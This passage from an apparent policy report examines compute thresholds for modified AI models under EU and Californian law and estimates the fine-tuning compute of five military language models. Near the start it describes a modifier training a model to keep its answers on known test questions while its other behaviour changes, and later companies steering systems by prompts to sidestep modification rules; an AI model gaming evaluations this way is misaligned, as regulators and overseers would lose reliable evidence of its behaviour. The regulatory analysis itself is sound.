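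Both methods need a threshold, which the study leaves open as a policy choice. The testing would probably be "moderately burdensome", according to the study. Modifiers could also cheat by training the model to preserve its answers to known test questions while changing the rest of its behaviour. Regulators could keep the questions secret, but modifiers would then lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is being able to check their status before release.

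### Testing whether a cheaper measure works

Since direct testing takes effort, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider measures of the modification process that might predict the change in behaviour. Besides compute, they list the cost of the modification, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as the number of weights it changes. They propose a protocol for checking these measures, one modification method at a time:

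1. Choose the measures that describe the method.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If one or more measures predict the movement well enough, use them to set the threshold.

The study's example is quantisation. Researchers would compress models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and compare the resulting profiles. In the study's table of measures, compute does not apply to quantisation, so a compute threshold could not detect even a severe loss of quality from it.

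The same protocol could test the one-third rule. Researchers could train one model further with 1, 10 and 33 percent of its original compute, on several kinds of data, and see whether the amount of compute or the kind of data better explained the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose such experiments but do not report any. The larger training runs would be expensive, and researchers would have to repeat the experiments when new training methods became common. Regulators could limit the cost by concentrating on a few popular methods, as the study recommends.

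### Joint testing of the original and modified models

Hacker and Holweg propose a more practical comparison, in which the original provider tests its model, the modifier repeats the tests on the modified version, and the two parties analyse the differences. The parties would also test the modified model in the modifier's intended setting. In one example, an insurance chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the original model does too, its provider is responsible, but if only the modified model does, the fault probably lies in the fine-tuning data.

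This requires access to the original model, which may be difficult if its developer keeps the weights private or has replaced the version the modifier used. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where providers would deposit unmodified copies. They consider this feasible because a copy takes up gigabytes or terabytes, but companies that treat their weights as trade secrets have little reason to take part. Hacker and Holweg would therefore add a new legal presumption against original providers who deposit no copy and can't otherwise show that their model was not at fault.

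They concede that full testing could be prohibitive for small firms, and propose a lighter version for them with a structured check of likely consequences, codes of conduct and documentation templates. Compute may not be the main obstacle. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) finds that a full audit takes minutes to hours of compute for fine-tuning methods like those it studied, and that access matters more. But it also warns that test results for one trained version do not apply to the next, even if the modifier follows the same recipe. A company that retrains its model every month would have to repeat the tests each time or audit the recipe over several runs. The US Food and Drug Administration partly solves this problem for medical devices. It can approve a plan for future changes in advance, and updates that meet the plan's criteria need no new application.

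Another difficulty is finding a baseline. The AI Act already uses a test based on effects for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the test is hard to apply directly to general-purpose systems, which usually have no original assessment of a particular purpose to compare with. Joint testing would have to supply that baseline, so companies and regulators would first need to agree on the tests.

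*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) objects, more basically, that Hacker and Holweg judge changes without first defining what belongs to the model. This matters when a company changes a model's standing instructions or the documents it consults, which can alter its answers without changing its weights. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a company using a high-risk system could get around the rules by steering it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then arguing that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same. Joint tests could expose this workaround if they covered the whole system.

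Instead of training a model further, companies can also use more compute when running it, for example by letting it reason longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run a model can usually replace about 99 percent of the training compute needed for a given level of ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none creates duties based on the compute used to run models.

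### Duties attached to the developer

Lawmakers could avoid measuring individual modifications by basing duties on the company. California and New York already do this in part, because their strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. If the states dropped the compute test, a company above that revenue would have duties for all its models and could not escape them by splitting a training run. Regulators would need audited accounts and a rule that combined affiliated companies.

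A company-based rule would impose costs on large firms that make only trivial modifications, such as a bank that fine-tunes a model to sort its emails. It would also miss a small firm that made a model dangerous. The coding experiment shows that a harmful change can require very little training. A large company might evade the rule by having an independent contractor modify and release the model, unless the law took into account who commissioned the work.

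Meyers and colleagues suggest counting a model's users instead. The number of users reflects how many people a model could affect, does not depend on any training method and is harder to manipulate than compute. However, it is known only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know it even then. A model with very few users could also still help one of them cause serious harm.

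### Why the Commission keeps compute

The European Commission considers it infeasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose, because models and their uses vary so much. It regards compute as the most suitable measure for now, despite its flaws. A threshold based on how much a modification changes a model's behaviour would face the same difficulty, since someone would have to decide which capabilities to test and how much change is significant.

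The Commission also wants most developers who modify models to have no provider duties. Its FAQ says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. In EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says legal certainty helps companies "from start-ups to major developers" innovate with confidence.

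The one-third rule serves this aim well, but it leaves harmful modifications that use little compute largely to other laws. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model can count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules, and may also have to pay damages under national law. These liabilities don't depend on a compute threshold and can give a modifier a reason to test its model before release, but courts usually get involved only after someone has been harmed.

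## How much military adaptation falls below every line

Enough detail has been published about five military language models to estimate their training compute, and all five fall below every line described so far. Even at the highest estimates, the closest used about a fifth of the compute that the EU's one-third rule allows. But the five models come from only three projects, and armed forces publish little about their work.

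The laws exclude much military-relevant adaptation from the start, so counting its compute is often unnecessary. Military-relevant adaptation means modifying an existing model to make it better at the tasks of armed forces, intelligence services or weapons systems.

### What the laws exclude before any counting

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private companies as well as armies, whether or not the system has been modified. *Recital 24* justifies the military part by citing the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and the role of public international law in defence policy.

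The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The law firm CMS says the Act may apply if the same system also supports border management or law enforcement. Even brief civilian use is enough for the Act to apply, according to a legal expert interviewed by Besliu (2026) in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. The boundary can be hard to find because national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes.

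It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models. The military paragraph mentions only "AI systems", while the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release mention "AI systems or AI models". This suggests the legislators left models out on purpose. The European Commission also treats models and systems as separate legal categories. In its view, an AI agent usually contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

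The opposing argument starts from the first sentence of the same paragraph, under which the whole Act leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The reasons in the recital also apply to models as much as to systems. It would be odd to exempt a targeting system because defence belongs to the member states and then require its developer to document the language model inside it for the Commission. On the wording alone, the case that the Act covers military models is stronger, but a court could easily give more weight to the treaty.

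The dispute affects few developers. A company that sells a general-purpose model to civilians has a provider's duties whether or not an army also buys it. An army that fine-tunes a model only for itself probably has none, because the Act covers providers of general-purpose models when they place them on the market. Putting a product into service for one's own use triggers duties only for systems. The dispute therefore matters only to companies that modify a model solely for armed forces and sell it to them, and even they would have a provider's duties only if their modifications exceeded the one-third line.

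California's SB 53 has no general military exemption, but in the text copied by AGORA, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The definition covers, among other things, the risk that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people by helping someone make a nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a person did it. A large frontier developer therefore does not have to assess the risk that US forces will lawfully use its model to kill people. The exception does not affect the compute count or cover foreign armies.

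Two other provisions of SB 53 matter for defence contractors. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. Developers may also remove information from their published reports to protect national security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as security permits, describe what they removed.

Many military developers are outside these jurisdictions. A Chinese institute that downloads an American model, fine-tunes it and keeps it in China places nothing on the EU market, and California's attorney general has no practical way to fine it. Other countries' AI laws may not cover military developers either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exclusions like the EU's recur across its sample and that the separate rules for defence are often unpublished.

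US export controls on military end users restrict certain goods and technology according to who will receive them and for what purpose, so applying them doesn't require counting training compute. But if anyone can download a model's weights, a foreign army can get them without an exporter.

### EdgeRunner 20B

The American company EdgeRunner AI did the largest of the five runs. Its software runs language models on soldiers' laptops without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to answer questions about military subjects.

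EdgeRunner AI began with military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers about its parts, and a third checked the results, repairing some and discarding others. This produced 1.6 million records. The company trained the model on these records ten times, using sequences of 4,096 tokens.

FitzGerald and colleagues do not give the total number of tokens, but the sequence length sets a ceiling. If every record filled a whole sequence, the run processed

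(1.6 × 10^6) × 4,096 × 10 ≈ 6.6 × 10^10 tokens

The original is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, so the fine-tuning took at most

6 × (3.6 × 10^9) × (6.6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The real figure is probably much lower, because most of the published sample questions and answers are short and several records can share one sequence. If the average record had 300 tokens, the run would have used about 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP.

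To calculate the fine-tuning's share of the original compute, a modifier would need to know how many tokens OpenAI trained on. FitzGerald and colleagues don't report this, but a rough lower limit is enough. The 66 billion fine-tuning tokens would equal one third of the original training only if OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b on about 200 billion. Ruiz and Sell (2024) write in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* that even models with three to seven billion parameters need trillions. If OpenAI used just 1 trillion, the fine-tuning took at most 6.6 percent of the original compute, or about 0.5 percent if the records averaged 300 tokens.

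EdgeRunner's ceiling is also below the EU's substitute line of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, at about 4 percent of it. Someone unfamiliar with this type of model might count all of its roughly 20 billion parameters, but that would raise the ceiling to only about 24 percent of the line.

Including the work of generating the data would not change the outcome. FitzGerald and colleagues do not state the size of the models that wrote and checked the records. Suppose they used 100 billion parameters per token and processed 10,000 tokens for every record that survived:

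2 × (1 × 10^11) × 10^4 × (1.6 × 10^6) ≈ 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Adding the training ceiling brings the total to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 14 percent of the substitute line. The company also did more than 40 fine-tuning runs to find the best settings, but the EU's annex excludes such experiments from the count.

EdgeRunner 20B, a small model, performed about as well as GPT-5 in the company's tests. GPT-5 was among the best models in the world at the time. The company compared the two on four military tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models are equal because three of the tests had fewer than 500 questions. On the 142-question cyber operations test, for example, EdgeRunner's error at medium effort was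 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, and the difference was still not significant.

The published military scores also don't include the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, so they don't show how much of the result came from fine-tuning. But most of the already small amount of compute apparently made little difference. A version trained on the records once, with a tenth of the compute, a different chat format and smaller batches, had an error only 1.6 percent higher on the largest test at medium effort, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

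### The US Army's TRACLM models

Ruiz and Sell work at an Army analysis centre that made three models called TRACLM. In 2022 the centre had used a small open-weight model to summarise documents during a large Army experiment, and found that it performed poorly on military jargon and descriptions of equipment. The analysts then downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens in total, as training data.

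Ruiz and Sell report the chips and hours for each run. Multiplying these by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the number of operations.

**TRACLM-v1** started from RedPajama-INCITE-Base-3B, a model with three billion parameters. The Army centre trained it on the publications once, using 16 Nvidia V100 chips for 18 hours. A V100 performs at most 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so the ceiling is

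16 × 18 × 3,600 × (1.25 × 10^14) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

The estimate from parameters and tokens is 1.4 × 10^18, about 90 times lower than the estimate from the chips. Either the chips were mostly idle or the run processed more text than the description suggests. The chips may well have been mostly idle, because the team trained on very small batches, which use chips inefficiently. An inspector who saw only the chip records could therefore have greatly overestimated the compute.

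The centre built **TRACLM-v2** on Meta's Llama 2 7B. It trained the model on the Army text for five passes, then on about 52,000 general questions and answers for another five. The two stages took eight hours on eight A40 chips, so they used at most 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

The second model answered questions well but had trouble with follow-up questions. For **TRACLM-v3**, the centre had a larger model turn the Army text into about 500,000 questions and answers, mixed in another 300,000 from a public dataset, and trained Mistral 7B on the result three times. Training took 26 hours on four A100 chips, or at most 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Including data creation, the project took about 72 hours. If the same four chips did all of it, the total was at most 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

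### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a Chinese model for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The Japan Times (2024), drawing on a Reuters investigation, reported that its six developers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The developers fine-tuned a Meta model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records.

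The developers' chips and number of passes over the data are not public. If every record had 4,096 tokens, the most Llama 2 accepts, and the developers made ten passes, the run processed 4.1 billion tokens and used 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This is 0.2 percent of the compute Meta used to train Llama 2 13B on about 2 trillion tokens.

The Japan Times names Llama 2 as the original model, but it may have been the first Llama, which has the same number of parameters. The first Llama accepts texts half as long as Llama 2 does, and Meta trained it on half as much data, so the share would still be 0.2 percent.

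### The five models together

The table uses the ceiling for each model. The shares for TRACLM-v3 and EdgeRunner 20B assume each original developer trained on 1 trillion tokens. That figure is probably too low, which would make the shares too high.

| Model | Original | Training data | Compute, at most | Share of original, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v1 | RedPajama 3B | 80 million tokens, once | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.9% |
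| TRACLM-v2 | Llama 2 7B | 80 million tokens and 52,000 questions, five times | 3.5 × 10^19 | 0.04% |
| TRACLM-v3 | Mistral 7B | 800,000 questions, three times | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.3% |
| ChatBIT | Llama 2 13B | 100,000 records, assumed ten times | 3.2 × 10^20 | 0.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | 1.6 million records, ten times | 1.4 × 10^21 | 6.6% |

Adding the data generation for TRACLM-v3 would raise its share to about 0.8 percent.

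The American thresholds are even higher. EdgeRunner AI would have needed about 70,000 times as much compute to reach 10^26 FLOP in one run. Adding the original model's training compute still leaves the total far too low, because these originals are small. Llama 2 13B and ChatBIT's fine-tuning together come to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/600 of the threshold in California's law. SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule's limit for data centres abroad applied only to originals trained with about 10^26 FLOP or more.

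Even the EU's one-third rule would not normally apply to the first two TRACLM models. The models they were adapted from took about 1.4 × 10^22 and 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, below the 10^23 at which the Commission usually begins to treat a model as general-purpose. The Army could have trained either TRACLM model for much longer without any rule applying.

### Adaptations without usable figures

The table omits the best-known American example because its developer, Scale AI, has published too little about it. *Defense Llama* describes a version of Meta's Llama trained on a "vast dataset" that includes military doctrine and international humanitarian law. It doesn't give the number of tokens, and even a "vast" dataset may be small compared with Llama's original training data. If the original model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 was, Scale AI would need more than 60,000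 times as much text as the Army's publications contain to reach the one-third threshold.

Scale AI fine-tuned the model partly to make it refuse less often. An employee told DefenseScoop (2024) that an officer who asks for help in an exercise and is told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will be very upset. The company therefore used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly to give the answers a suitable tone. Changing a model's tone and its willingness to answer usually takes far less data than teaching it a new field.

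In the same week, Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents and that Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. It is unclear from the report whether either company changed the weights. A company adds no training compute if it runs the original model or only gives it documents to consult. EdgeRunner's product combines a fine-tuned model with a search through the user's own documents.

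ChatBIT is unlikely to be an isolated case in China. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and the defence industry are probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence work. Its evidence comes from Chinese military media and research, which are a more reliable guide to what people propose and publish than to what units use.

Image recognition for drones is a different case, because a compute line for general-purpose models does not apply to it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a detector that needs 2 × 10^11 operations to process an image, and goes through 100,000 pictures of vehicles 100 times. With the backward pass costing twice as much as the forward pass, the run takes

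3 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^5 × 100 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

This amount of compute is below the ceiling for each of the five language models. The developer could use a million times as much and still have no duties under these rules, because a model that only finds vehicles in pictures is not a general-purpose model under EU law or a foundation model under California law. In its guidelines, the Commission applies the same reasoning to models that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only play games or increase the resolution of images.

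### What share falls below every line

All five models with usable data, and all three projects behind them, fall below every line, but this does not show that all military adaptation does. Even if the three projects were a random sample, the true share below every line could be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

A better estimate would need a list of military models with their training data, and literature reviews do not provide one. Vasankari and Koski searched for publications from 2022 to 2025 on generative AI in the military and got 24,100 results. Apart from institutional sites, they checked the first 200 results, and selected 49 publications for closer study. The number of papers is not a count of models, because many papers may describe no new model and several can describe the same one.

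The published cases are also a biased sample, because projects are more likely to be published when they use unclassified data or modest hardware, or when the team has a reason to advertise, such as a product to sell. The biggest projects are the most likely to be secret. For example, Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* reports that France has invested in a classified supercomputer called Asgard. Outsiders could not see a large training run on it.

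Small projects can also stay hidden because they are secret or because nobody writes them up. Ruiz and Sell mention earlier exploratory Army experiments that remain unpublished. If hundreds of units each fine-tune a small model and write nothing about it, the published cases could make military runs look larger than they usually are. Nearly all projects could then fall below every line, even if a few secret programmes account for most of the compute.

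The amount of available data is a better reason to expect small runs. A team that wants a model to know military doctrine has a limited amount of doctrine to teach it:

| Original model | Tokens needed to reach one third | Equivalent passes through the Army's 80 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 670 billion | 8,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b, using the EU's substitute | 1.5 trillion | 19,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.2 trillion | 65,000 |
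| Kimi K2.5 | 10 trillion | 130,000 |

FitzGerald and colleagues found that five to ten passes through the training text best balanced military skill with preserving the model's general abilities. With ten passes, a developer starting from Llama 2 would need about 67 billion tokens of distinct text, over 800 times the size of the Army's collection. A developer starting from Llama 3.1 405B would need 520 billion.

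Intelligence services may well have enough data for their fine-tuning to reach the compute thresholds. Intercepted messages, sensor readings and satellite images could supply trillions of tokens, and a service might train on them in bulk. Nearly all fine-tuning on doctrine, manuals and questions probably stays below the thresholds, but the public evidence doesn't support a confident estimate for classified work with raw intelligence.

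### What could cross a line

Under one disputed reading of California's running total, the original developer's compute counts toward the total of a contractor that fine-tunes the model. A modification as small as EdgeRunner's could then make the contractor a frontier developer if the original model took more than 10^26 operations to train. A contractor with more than $500 million in revenue, such as Lockheed Martin, would have the duties of a large frontier developer. The Army probably would not have these duties, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations.

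Even then, the contractor's transparency report might reveal little. The contractor would have to publish it when supplying the model, but could remove sensitive details. It would not have to assess lawful federal uses as catastrophic risks, and a conflicting contract could override the duty. Still, this is the only one of the rules that would apply to such a small modification.

The limited supply of military text doesn't constrain reinforcement learning in simulation, because a simulator can produce as much training material as a developer can pay for. FitzGerald and colleagues write that EdgeRunner AI is investigating reinforcement learning and experimenting with pretraining on its own large military collection.

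Suppose an army trains Llama 3.1 8B to plan missions in a simulator and the model writes 50,000 tokens in each attempt. One third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model generates 24 tokens for every token it trains on, as in the *Divergent Paths* experiments, each generated token costs 2.25 operations per parameter, including its share of the training. The number of attempts is then

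(2.4 × 10^23) / (2.25 × 8 × 10^9 × 50,000) ≈ 270 million

An army could afford to run that many simulated missions. At the chip price and speed used earlier for commercial modifications, the computing would cost about $410,000, or perhaps several times more because generating text uses chips less efficiently. If the EU's direct count leaves out generation, the army could run about 2.4 billion attempts before reaching the line.

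**Training from scratch.** *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that covers NATO research, reports the view that armed forces must develop their own language models if they are to embrace generative AI fully. A model trained from scratch has no original, so no rule on modifications applies, and it would have to reach the lines for new models by itself. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would not do so:

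6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations and about a sixteenth of the American threshold of 10^26. A run of 10^26 operations would cost around $170 million, while the initial budget of France's whole defence AI plan in 2024 was €130 million, according to Tech Newsday.

An army can also ask the company that made a model to adapt it. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry agreed to buy models, software and services from the French company Mistral AI, according to Gend's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement*. If Mistral trained one of its own models further for the ministry, the one-third rule would not apply, however much compute the training used, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions of its own model as the same model.

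In California, an original developer must add later training to its model's total. If the model was already above 10^26 operations, making a military version doesn't change the developer's status, though supplying a "substantially modified version" would require a transparency report. If the model was at 9 × 10^25, a military version that added more than 10^25 would take it over the line. This is one of the few realistic ways that adapting a model for an army could itself trigger a duty under these laws.

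### Using compute lines to detect military conversion

If governments had agreed to treat crossing a compute line in these laws as a sign that someone had converted a civilian model to military use, they would not have flagged any of the five models. The US Army described three of them openly, one came from researchers linked to the Chinese military, and the developer of the fifth compares it with GPT-5 on military questions.

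Lowering the line would not help much. Governments would need a fixed line of about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP to detect all five at their ceilings, and a single H100 chip can perform that many operations in a day at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1. Such a line would also cover a great deal of civilian work, since Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of modified Llama models. Inspectors would still have to look at the training data, because training a model on a million questions about artillery takes the same compute as a million questions about tax.

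The equipment is hard to monitor too. Making TRACLM-v3 took one workstation with four chips. Ruiz and Sell point to methods that let people fine-tune models with 70 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards. They expect that any organisation in the US Department of Defense may eventually be able to make its own model on demand. An agreement that relied on finding large clusters would miss models made in these ways.

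Legislators did not write these laws to find military conversions, so the laws can be useless for that and still serve their own purposes well. California's law is meant to track the most advanced models, and the EU's AI Act deliberately leaves defence to others. Centre for Future Generations (2026) criticises the EU's exclusion for combining two separate problems, domestic surveillance and the use of force in war, but it also calls the exclusion a design choice.

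The reply defends the laws, but it also means that a treaty could not simply copy their compute thresholds. Existing military rules depend mostly on a system's purpose. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* describes how NATO's principles for responsible AI and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons apply to suppliers through procurement and programme terms. An army's contracts can require tests and records for a fine-tuned model of any size. But other governments cannot see most of those records. Besliu reports doubts about oversight even within the EU, where no single institution can track AI systems from EU-funded defence projects after the funding ends.

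International talks have not filled the gap. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that global forums on AI pay too little attention to military uses of open models. An agreement could still use compute lines to limit the training of very large original models, whoever trains them, because those runs need thousands of chips for weeks. Its drafters would have to assume that an army can convert any model it can obtain to military use, since the conversion may take four chips and a day.
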